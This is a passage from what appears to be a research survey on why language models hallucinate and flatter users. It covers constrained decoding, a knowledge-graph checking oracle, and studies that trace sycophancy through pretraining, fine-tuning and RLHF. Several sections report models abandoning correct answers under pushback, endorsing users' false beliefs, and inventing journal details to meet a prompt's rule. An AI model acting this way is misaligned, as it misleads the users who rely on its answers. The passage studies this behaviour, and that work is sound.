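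LeCun's formula also counts any wrong token as a failure of the whole text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) relaxes this by accepting any output within a set distance of the reference. A report with one clumsy phrase could then pass. But distance between texts is a crude measure of truth, because changing "4 May" to "19 August" can make a report false while altering very little text.

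### Models that do not write from left to right

Researchers can use diffusion language models to test whether writing from left to right causes hallucination. These models start with a sequence of blanks and fill them in over many steps, not necessarily from beginning to end. Each step can use the text on both sides of a blank.

*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared two diffusion models with similar left-to-right models, all at temperature 0. LLaDA-8B has nearly the same architecture and size as LLaMA-3-8B. Dream-7B started from Qwen2.5-7B's weights, so those two should share much of their knowledge.

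| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B (left to right) | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B (left to right) | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, among short questions the model attempted | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Questions about nonexistent things that the model failed to reject | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| Share of claims in long answers that were correct | 41% | 27% | 38% | 35% |

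The diffusion models hallucinated more on all three measures. They also failed in distinctive ways, such as sometimes filling in a stray number or programming term near the end of the text, then writing towards it and abandoning the question. Guo and Tan found this in 38% of a sample of LLaDA's faulty outputs and 58% of Dream's. Neither model could revise a token after filling it in, so early mistakes became permanent, much as they do in left-to-right writing.

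More steps improved Dream's long answers but not LLaDA's. Guo and Tan attribute the difference to LLaDA's decoding rule, which in practice filled in most of the text from left to right.

The results show that a model can hallucinate heavily without choosing tokens at random and without writing strictly from left to right, as one would expect from the statistical proofs. They don't establish that diffusion is worse in general. The four models had not gone through post-training, and all of them did badly. The diffusion models' training had also not prepared them for blocks as long as those in the test, and Guo and Tan did not test newer versions that can edit tokens they have already written.

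### How much of the error is sampling noise

The captioning results give a rough estimate of how much error comes from random choice. Moving from sampling at temperature 1 to greedy decoding reduced the share of captions with an invented object by 13% in LLaVA, 27% in Qwen2.5-VL and 12% in InternVL3, so most of the faulty captions had a cause other than random choice. Sampling noise also caused Falcon-7B's decline at high temperature and the gibberish that GPT-2 wrote when Holtzman and colleagues sampled from its full distribution.

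The confident false answers in Huang and colleagues' study come from the learned distribution itself. A different sampling method usually returns the same false answer or another one, and a lower temperature makes the original false answer more likely. These experiments do not show whether sycophancy comes from the distribution or from the sampling, because they did not test whether a model changes its answer when a user disagrees.

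## Experiments that constrain the output

Constrained decoding blocks answers that break a fixed rule, whereas changing the sampling method leaves every possible answer open. Developers mostly use it so that other software can read a model's output, because one misplaced bracket can make a whole file unreadable. Some researchers also see it as a way to stop hallucination, since a model can't output anything the rule forbids. The results depend on whether the rule covers only the form of an answer or also its content.

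### How masking works

A constrained decoder repeats the same steps for every token. A parser, which is a program that tracks where the text stands in the grammar, lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid output. The decoder sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, which researchers call masking, then rescales the rest and samples from the result. An allowed token x that had a probability of p(x) now has:

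q(x) = p(x) ÷ (total probability of all allowed tokens)

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that grammar-constrained decoding works with any model that generates one token at a time, using either greedy decoding or random sampling, as long as the developer can access the next-token probabilities.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a language for operations on bits, where a valid expression might be "(bvand s t)". After "(bv", only the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor fit, so the next token can begin with "a", "l" or "o", while "x" gets a probability of zero.

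If the parser works correctly and the model has enough tokens to finish, the output is guaranteed to match the grammar, but not to be true. A grammar for dates accepts both 4 May and 19 August, and masking doesn't change their relative probabilities.

### A required field can force a fabrication

Here is an invented example. A company uses a model to turn old letters into database records, and each record has a required field for a date of birth. For one person, the unconstrained model writes "unknown" 60% of the time and a date 40% of the time. The correct date accounts for 4 of those 40 percentage points, and false dates account for the other 36. A mask that accepts only dates removes "unknown" and divides the other probabilities by 0.4:

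| Output | No constraint | Date required | Date or null accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unknown" or null | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Correct date | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| False date | 36% | 90% | 36% |

One in ten of the dates is correct in every column, so the mask has only removed the option to abstain and has not made the model's knowledge any worse. Greedy decoding has the same problem. It would always answer "unknown" without the mask, and with the mask it would always give the most probable date, correct or not.

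If a model abstains with probability a and gives a false answer with probability f, a mask that bars abstention raises the rate of false answers to f ÷ (1 − a). The increase is largest for models that abstain often. If further training raised the rate of "unknown" in the example to 95% and cut false dates to 4.5%, the required field would bring false dates back up to 90%.

Accepting a null value (an entry that means "no data") solves the problem only if the model uses it. The last column assumes the model moves all 60% from "unknown" to null. If the prompt never mentions null, the model might give "unknown" 59% and null 1%. The mask would then remove "unknown", null would rise to only about 2%, and false dates would still make up 88% of outputs. The developer therefore has to change the prompt as well as the schema. These two changes are enough to prevent the extra fabrications, so the extra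 fabrications are not intrinsic to the model.

### Valid beginnings with improbable endings

Masking can also distort the choice among valid outputs, because it checks only whether a token could lead to a valid ending, without accounting for how likely that ending is. In a second invented example, a field accepts the name of a month or the word "None". The model's first token is "A" with a probability of 0.9, because it usually goes on to write "A date is not on record". After "A", it writes "April" or "August" only 1% of the time. It writes "None", which is always valid, with the remaining probability of 0.1.

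The mask allows "A" because two months begin with it. At the next step it removes "date", leaving only the endings of "April" and "August", so the decoder outputs a month 90% of the time. Without the mask, the model assigns months a probability of only 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, compared with 0.1 for "None", so months make up about 8% of the probability of valid outputs. Masking causes a model that would nearly always abstain to fabricate a month in most cases.

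The example depends on a tokenizer being able to split the same word in different ways. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) found that masked greedy decoding sometimes chooses an unusual split. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that mismatches between tokens and a grammar's symbols can significantly lower accuracy.

The distortion can also arise without unusual splits. Özgü and colleagues describe a grammar that accepts the 16 five-digit strings of zeros and ones that start with 1, plus the string 00000. If the model gives every string the same probability, each of the 17 valid strings should appear 1/17 of the time. But masking gives the first digit an equal chance of being 0 or 1, and after a first 0 it allows only zeros, so 00000 appears half the time. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the decoder keeps a beginning even when most of its probable continuations are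 errors, which amplifies outputs to which the model gives low probability.

The simplest correction is to let the model write freely and discard outputs until one is valid. This leaves the relative probabilities of valid outputs unchanged. In the example with months, 10.9% of outputs are valid, so it takes about nine attempts on average. A complicated grammar can require far too many attempts.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, aim for the same distribution while discarding less. They multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from that point, would produce a valid output. This gives 0.9 × 0.01 for "A" and 0.1 × 1 for "None", which normalize to the correct 8% and 92%. Calculating the chance exactly would mean adding up every possible continuation, so their algorithm, ASAp, estimates it. The estimate starts at 100% for every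 allowed beginning and falls whenever sampling reveals invalid continuations. One output that starts with "A" would reveal that 99% of the continuations are invalid, and the next attempt would choose "A" only 8% of the time. Park and colleagues report that ASAp's outputs often have a higher probability under the model than those from plain masking.

Real grammars have many more dead ends. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. The paper instead proposes taking a complete valid output and repeatedly rewriting it from some point onwards. A third approach keeps a population of partial outputs and periodically resamples them. *TreeCoder* (2025) notes that all three methods eventually reach the right distribution but differ in speed and memory use.

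Özgü and colleagues instead train a small predictor in advance. It learns from 1,000 unconstrained outputs how likely the text is to end up valid, given the parser's current state and the next token. They tested it with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for bit operations. The resulting output distribution was four to five times closer to the target than that of plain masking, and a simple version of the predictor took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. ASAp, which they limited to 100 samples per grammar, did worse than plain masking on 11 of the 14 grammars. On four database queries, the predictor's results were mixed. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself while the mask is in place.

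All of these methods restore the model's own preferences among valid outputs, which helps when those preferences are good. They would not help in the example with the required date of birth. The model assigns 40% probability to dates there, including 36% to false dates, so even a perfectly aligned decoder would still give a false date 90% of the time. In the example with months, alignment reduces fabrication only because the schema accepts "None".

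### Whether format rules harm reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reason less well when they have to answer in a format such as JSON, a common notation for data. They compared free text with instructions to use a format, with a provider's "JSON mode", and with a two-step method in which the model answers freely and then converts its answer. Converting afterwards cost almost nothing in accuracy. The table shows how many school-level math problems the models solved when only the instructions changed:

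| Model | Free text | JSON | JSON with specified fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

These losses can't come from masking, because the format rules were only in the prompt. Some of them may not reflect worse reasoning. Tam and colleagues say that parsing errors were not the main cause of the losses, but they report that 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to these problems failed to parse. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers almost always parsed, so parsing errors don't explain its loss. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect, and Claude's score with specified fields had a standard deviation of 23 points across nine prompts.

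One cause is clear from a different task, joining the last letters of several words. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. A schema that puts the reasoning first would avoid this.

Tam and colleagues conclude that stricter formats generally do more harm, but their results for a newer model, GPT-4o mini, don't fit that conclusion well. OpenAI's strict schema option, which guarantees that the output matches a given schema, scored higher than the looser JSON mode on all three reasoning tasks. On the math problems, it scored 91.7%, compared with 87.0% for JSON mode and 94.6% for free text. On the last-letter task, it scored 86.1%, compared with 83.1% for free text. The differences between the strict schema and free text were smaller than the variation between prompts.

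The dispute is largely about which part of the process causes the loss. *The Format Tax* (2026) defines the tax as performance in free text minus performance under the format, and varies the prompt's content separately from the enforcement of the grammar. This is the right comparison, because enforcing the grammar cannot cause a loss that appears without it. *Lost in Space* (2025) studied formats using 1.28 million outputs from eight models, and concluded that even subtle differences between formats deserve attention.

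Constraints can also improve accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on a task that required choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented mistakes in selecting one. The correct answer was always on the list, whereas in the required-date example the schema excluded the honest answer.

### Changing facts to satisfy a rule

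A rule in the prompt can lead to fabrication even if the decoder doesn't enforce it. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Junichiro Niimi asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The request was deliberately difficult, since most of the best-known papers on these topics appeared at conferences. The prompt also required the models to fill in every field, including volume and page numbers, so it didn't allow "I don't know" as an answer. Twenty students looked up the papers on Google Scholar, and the research team checked their work.

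Each model answered once with reasoning and once with little or none, which gave 250 records per condition:

| Type of record | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper that breaks the journal rule | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper falsely listed as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
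| Paper that does not exist | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Remainder, apparently real journal articles | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

With reasoning, the models broke the rule much less often but altered more facts. For instance, a reasoning model listed the well-known Autoformer paper, which appeared at NeurIPS, as an IEEE journal article with a made-up issue number and pages. Of the nonexistent papers the reasoning models produced, 44% were supposed surveys or reviews, whose titles are easy to make up for any topic. The increase in false journal listings was statistically significant in both models, but the increase in nonexistent papers was significant only in Gemini.

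The last row, which is 100% minus the other three, gives a more favorable picture than the paper's title. Violations fell by 61.6 points in GPT-5.2, and most of that drop was matched by an increase in records that apparently satisfied the rule honestly. Without reasoning, only 56% of GPT-5.2's records and 63% of Gemini's were accurate in every detail, although the paper says the models maintained factual accuracy. With reasoning, the figure rose to 66% for GPT-5.2 and fell to 49% for Gemini.

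Niimi argues that the models had learned the facts they distorted, because models tend to memorize heavily cited papers. That is plausible for Autoformer, but he did not test whether the same model could name the correct venue for each distorted paper when it was allowed to name conferences. He recommends giving models a way to decline, such as permission to say "I don't know". No condition in the experiment did this, so the results can't show how many of the false records it would have prevented.

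### Constraints that carry facts

A rule can also restrict the content of an answer. *TreeCoder* mentions this use in entity disambiguation, where a model decides which person or place a name refers to, and in closed information extraction, where every extracted fact must use entries from a fixed catalogue. The decoder masks any token that would lead to a name outside the list.

Suppose a model has to name the supervisor of a dissertation and may choose only from a list of the university's professors. It can still choose the wrong professor, though it can't invent one. If the supervisor worked elsewhere, every permitted answer is false unless the list includes "none of these". Masking tokens that don't fit the list can also turn an unlisted name into a listed one that starts the same way, such as "Joanna Reed" into "John Ellis". A reader who checks only that the professor exists will miss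 the error, so the constraint can make falsehoods both rarer and harder to notice.

A knowledge graph allows tighter rules. It stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, for example that a river "flows through" a state. A decoder can then allow only chains of triples that are in the graph, though the chain it produces may still answer a different question from the one the user asked.

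For program code, a decoder can enforce rules about types, for example that a function expecting a date never receives a name. A program that gives X's birthday as 4 May would pass this check even if the date were wrong. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes ChopChop, a framework that enforces such semantic rules as well as syntax. According to the paper, the benefit depends on how well the constraint matches the language that the code should be in. When the two matched, the small model Gemma-2-2B gained more than the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B. *Lost in Space* likewise found that smaller models produce invalid output more often, which gives a mask more to correct.

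To exclude more false answers, the person writing a rule has to supply more facts. For example, a rule that accepts only "19 August" after "X was born on" guarantees a true answer, but the person who wrote it has already answered the question, and the model contributes only the wording.

### The Licensing Oracle

In *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), Ackermann and Emanuilov draw a much stronger conclusion from a system that checks answers against a knowledge graph. They reject the argument by Kalai and colleagues that scoring rewards models for guessing, and write that hallucination "can only be eliminated through external truth-validation and abstention modules". Their evidence comes from their earlier experiments in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025).

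The Licensing Oracle is an external repair that checks the model's finished answer against a knowledge graph instead of masking tokens. A program first retrieves the part of the graph relevant to the question, and the model writes an answer. Another program then extracts the answer's claims as triples. If any claim is missing from the graph or breaks a rule (for example, that a river's source must be higher than its mouth), the system replaces the answer with "I don't know".

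Ackermann and Emanuilov tested it on questions about rivers in the United States:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned on the facts | 8.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned to abstain | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with text retrieval | 89.5% |
| Graph retrieval with the Licensing Oracle | 89.1% |

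The oracle also had an "abstention precision" of 100% and gave no false answers to questions that the graph could not support. Both scores follow almost entirely from how the paper defines them, because the oracle is graded against the same graph it uses to check claims. An abstention counts as appropriate if the graph does not support the claim, and the oracle abstains when the graph does not contain the claim. An answer counts as a failure only if the system gives it without the graph's support, which the oracle is designed to prevent. The perfect scores on a second set of 595 questions, about philosophers, have the same explanation, so they don't show that the method generalizes.

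The evaluation also assumes that the program extracts claims perfectly. Suppose an answer reads "The Colorado, which rises in Utah, flows through Arizona", and the program extracts only the part about Arizona. The oracle would approve the whole sentence, although the river rises in the state of Colorado. If the program found no claims, the published algorithm would release the answer unchecked.

About 15% of the attributes in the graph came from a language model, which filled in missing measurements and alternative names. If the model invented a river's length, the oracle would treat it as fact. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge this circularity. They also report that the system rejected only 50% of the claims that broke a rule, which is hard to reconcile with the algorithm, since as written it should reject all of them.

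*Incentives or Ontology?* also explains abstention precision differently, as meaning that every answer the oracle let through was correct. The earlier paper measures that separately, as licensed answer accuracy, on which the oracle also scored 100%.

The system seems useful within its domain. If every answer it released was correct, the remaining 10.9% of questions must have ended in "I don't know". Text retrieval alone answered about the same share of questions correctly, but it had no way to abstain, so it got the other 10.5% wrong. The oracle may have replaced errors with abstentions while losing few correct answers. This comparison is rough, because the two systems used different retrieval methods and different numbers of questions, and each ran only once.

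Outside its database, the oracle can't distinguish a true claim from a false one. If the graph covers 30% of users' questions, the system can answer at most 30% of them, however much the model has learned. The oracle also checks each triple separately, so it would reject a correct conclusion that follows from two recorded facts but isn't recorded itself. Ackermann and Emanuilov add that the oracle can't resolve ambiguous questions such as "Which Colorado?" or handle facts that change over time, and that it doesn't apply to open-ended conversation.

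The experiments also don't support the word "only". A filter that compares answers with a database blocks false ones whatever caused them. It would work equally well on a model that guesses because of its training and on a student who guesses in an exam, so its success is little evidence about why models hallucinate. To show that changing incentives fails, Ackermann and Emanuilov would have needed to train a model with a penalty for wrong answers and credit for abstaining. Instead, they fine-tuned one small model on examples that replaced wrong answers with "I don't know". That model already scored below the 20% they give for random guessing among five options. They also concede in the earlier paper that other architectural solutions remain possible.

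### Why no grammar can forbid flattery

A grammar permits or forbids a text based on the text alone, but whether a reply is sycophantic also depends on the facts. "Your proof is correct" is candid if the proof is correct and sycophantic if it is flawed. A fixed grammar therefore cannot forbid the sycophantic reply without also forbidding the candid one. A developer could supply a different grammar for each prompt, but someone would first have to determine whether the proof is correct, and the grammar would then only enforce that person's judgement.

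Masking also does not undo the effect of a user's opinion. Suppose a user suggests that X was born on 4 May, and the model then assigns a probability of 0.6 to 4 May, 0.2 to the correct date, 19 August, and 0.2 to replies without a date. A mask that allows only dates raises the first two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. The false date is still three times as likely as the correct one, and the model can no longer reply that it is unsure.

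Constraints on format can suppress some habits that accompany flattery. A mask can block the opening "Great question", though the model can express the same praise in other words. A schema can require a verdict before any remarks to the user, so that earlier compliments can't influence it, but the user's opinion is still in the prompt and can. Requiring at least one criticism would create the same problem as the required date of birth, because the model would have to make up a fault in a flawless proof.

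The tutor bot told never to give out solutions poses the same problem. A mask can block the text "x = 7", but it would let through "x is one more than six".

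## Sycophancy measured at each stage of training

Studies of training stages test for sycophancy, which the experiments on data and sampling did not. Some developers publish a copy of their model, called a checkpoint, from the end of each training stage. Researchers can ask every checkpoint the same questions and see at which stage agreement with users begins. Agreement that begins in pretraining may result from fitting the model to text, while agreement that begins later more likely comes from post-training.

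### An early disagreement

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes how early studies reached opposite answers. In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave models short biographies in which a user stated an opinion, then asked a question about the same topic. Large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's base PaLM models with at least 62 billion parameters, but instruction tuning strengthened it.

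In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. The base models davinci and davinci-002 sided with the user roughly 53% to 57% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly sided with users.

Also in 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in human preferences. They found sycophancy in five chat assistants, then analyzed human comparisons that Anthropic had used for training. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Both people and the models trained on their judgements sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one. Many researchers have since treated preference optimization as the main cause.

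### How preference optimization can amplify agreement

RLHF relies on a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons to give each response a score. Training then raises the language model's average score, with a penalty for moving away from the distribution it started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this process increases agreement with false beliefs. If training reached its ideal end point, the probability of response y to prompt x would be:

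π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the starting distribution, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.)

Suppose a user says that X was born on 4 May, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. The reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. With β = 0.5, optimization multiplies the weight of agreement by e², or about 7.4, relative to correction. The weights become 1.48 and 0.80, so the model now agrees 65% of the time. Other values give these results:

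| False agreement before | Reward advantage of agreeing | β | False agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1 | 2 | 29% |
| 20% | +1 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 20% | −1 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 1% | +1 | 0.5 | 7% |

The same optimization removes most of the false agreement when the reward favors correction. The last row shows that the effect also depends on the starting model. Optimization multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so a model that almost never agreed with a false claim would still rarely agree afterward.

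The general condition uses an indicator A, which is 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise:

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) ÷ average of exp(r/β)

Both the covariance and the average are taken over responses from the starting model. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than correcting ones. This condition simplifies to comparing average rewards when optimization is weak, but under strong optimization a few responses with very high rewards can determine whether agreement rises.

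For example, suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 3. Agreement then has the lower average reward, 0.3. With β = 2, false agreement falls from 20% to 17%. With β = 0.5, the charming responses gain so much weight that false agreement rises to 58%, although a developer who checked only the average rewards would expect it to fall.

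The reward advantage comes from human comparisons of responses. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, a one-point advantage means that raters choose the agreeing response 73% of the time. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward model favors the kind of response with the higher average log-odds of being chosen, even if raters choose the other kind in most comparisons. For example, raters might choose agreement 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear. Agreement would then win 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds would slightly favor correction.

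Raters might favor agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, but they do not test this.

They tested whether real reward models favor agreement. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a fine-tuned model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others.

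These results support the mechanism, but the reward models favored correction on most of the questions, so preference optimization need not increase sycophancy everywhere. The gaps may differ in actual training, because the model wrote these responses under instructions to agree or to correct. Still, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic overall than its fine-tuned predecessor. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025, saying it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback.

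### A penalty for agreement

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. If m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing responses and m₀ is the average among correcting ones, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase is:

λ = max{0, β · ln(m₁/m₀)}

In the first example, λ = 0.5 × ln 7.39 = 1, which cancels the reward advantage and brings false agreement back down from 65% to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the corrected policy is closest, by the proof's measure, to the one ordinary RLHF produces.

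The penalty does not reduce the original 20%, which is sycophancy the model had before preference optimization. It also requires a way to detect agreement and to identify which of the users' beliefs are false, because penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

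### How far a claim moves a model

The theory does not explain why the starting model agrees 20% of the time. Yao and colleagues investigated this with 13 checkpoints from the OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral lineages. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama-3.1 base model. All the models in the main experiments have 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took questions from four multiple-choice datasets and presented each one both alone and after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

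They measured three quantities from the probabilities of the answer letters:

- The gap is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested answer.
- The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces the gap.
- A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the most probable one.

A flip therefore requires a push at least as large as the original gap. In this invented example, a user suggests 4 May to two models that both know the right date:

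| | Loosely held answer | Firmly held answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 19 August, before | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Probability of 4 May, before | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Gap before the suggestion | 1.10 | 3.86 |
| Push | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Gap after the suggestion | −0.51 | 2.25 |
| Flip? | Yes | No |

The user's suggestion makes the odds of 4 May over 19 August five times higher in both models, but only the first model's answer changes. Counting changed answers would make the second model seem less sycophantic, even though the suggestion shifted its odds by the same factor.

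This distinction matters because post-training makes models much firmer, increasing the lead of a model's preferred answer over the runner-up by a factor of about 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and dataset. Accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on most datasets. When the claim came before the question, released models flipped less often than their base models, even though the claim pushed them at least as much.

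### Deference in base models

Yao and colleagues found that every base model shifted towards the claim in its prompt. They also compared ten pairs of sentences that presented the claim differently, such as one attributing it to a professor and another to a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across five model lineages and four datasets, the same sentence had more influence on both the base model and its released, post-trained descendant in 196 of 200 comparisons. Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining.

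Much of this effect seems to come from the mere mention of an answer rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it moved models 50–100% as far toward B as a professor's statement that the answer was B. In the base models, a stranger described as almost always wrong had about as much influence as the bare mention. A professor's or user's opinion multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by only about a further 2.7 beyond the effect of the mention.

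The ranking doesn't match reliability very well either. The most influential sentence was "I insist the answer is B", which gives no reason to trust the user. Base models' answers therefore depend on who is speaking, but also on forceful wording and the mere presence of an answer letter.

Post-training changed the strength of these effects. The released OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models gave a professor or user much more influence, multiplying the odds by roughly 7 to 55 compared with a bare mention. The Llama-3.1 lineage stayed close to its base model. All the lineages learned to discount the unreliable stranger slightly, which is an improvement.

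Yao and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1 models of up to 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion. The push did not shrink as the models got larger. Larger base models gave relatively more weight to the professor than to the user, so some of the ability to weigh sources by expertise also comes from pretraining.

### Capitulation in conversation

In a second experiment, each model first answered a question, and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This objection contains no new information and doesn't suggest another answer. Yao and colleagues sorted each model's correct answers into five equal groups, from the least to the most firmly held.

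On the main dataset, the base models of Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral gave up at most 20% of their correct answers in nearly every group, and almost none in the firmest group. There is no result for OLMo-2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. The released models gave up more than half of their least firmly held answers, with Llama-3.1 Instruct giving up nearly all of them. They also gave up between 6% and 52% of their firmest answers.

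This behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning in both Tülu 3 and OLMo-2. In Tülu 3, the fine-tuned checkpoint gave up its answers most often, and preference optimization reduced the rate. In OLMo-2, the rate rose at each stage. Preference optimization can therefore strengthen or weaken capitulation, as Shapira and colleagues' theory allows.

Models changed their answers much more often when the user named an alternative. Post-trained models changed 12–52% of their correct answers when the user put "I think the answer is B" before the question, and 61–100% when the user sent the same sentence after the model had answered. The released versions of OLMo-2, Mistral and Llama-3.1 adopted the user's answer on all or nearly all of the questions they had answered most firmly. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a response to evidence should depend on how sure the model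 was.

Qwen2.5 Instruct, by contrast, changed only about a quarter of its most firmly held answers, fewer than its base model did, though it almost always changed its least firmly held ones. A post-trained model can therefore keep some resistance to a user's disagreement.

The evidence that capitulation comes from post-training is stronger for bare objections than for named alternatives. Llama-3.1's base model adopted the named alternative on about half of its questions, however firmly it had held its original answer. But Yao and colleagues report that Genadi and colleagues found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters also abandoned their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. Blank and colleagues found that capitulation grew mainly during preference optimization. These studies used different models and methods, so the results of the main experiment may not hold for all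 base models.

### Three benchmarks at every checkpoint

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested more varied behavior in SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). The rebuttal benchmark, SycEval, measures how often a model changes a correct answer to an incorrect one when a user argues for a wrong answer. The opinion benchmark uses Perez's biographies to measure how often the model sides with the user.

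The social benchmark, ELEPHANT, covers requests for personal advice, posts by people whom other readers judged to be in the wrong, and statements that rest on an assumption. It measures whether a response comforts the user, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's premise without question. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

| Benchmark and model | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
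|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
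| Social, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine rows, the fine-tuned model already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four rows, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

The 92% figure understates the effect of preference training on the opinion benchmark, where 50% is neutral. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above neutral after fine-tuning and 42.0 points above after preference training, so fine-tuning accounts for 83% of the tendency by that measure. The largest late increase, 11.7 points in OLMo 3, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Such rewards are supposed to track correctness, so this increase doesn't fit an explanation based only on human preferences.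 Yang and colleagues don't identify its cause.

The social scores also average over changes in opposite directions. After preference training, OLMo 3 avoided direct guidance more often in its replies to people judged to be in the wrong (84%, up from 66%), but accepted their premise less often (71%, down from 88%). The table's social scores leave out both measures. If they included all seven measures of open-ended responses, preference training would also raise the average slightly in Tülu 3, making five increases out of nine, all still small.

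Even so, fine-tuning had the larger effect on social sycophancy. The fine-tuned OLMo 3 comforted the user in 84% of its replies to requests for advice, compared with 47% of the base model's coherent replies and 19% of replies written by people. The base-model figures are less certain because Yang and colleagues discarded 52–85% of the base models' responses as incoherent or unresponsive.

### What the fine-tuning data contain

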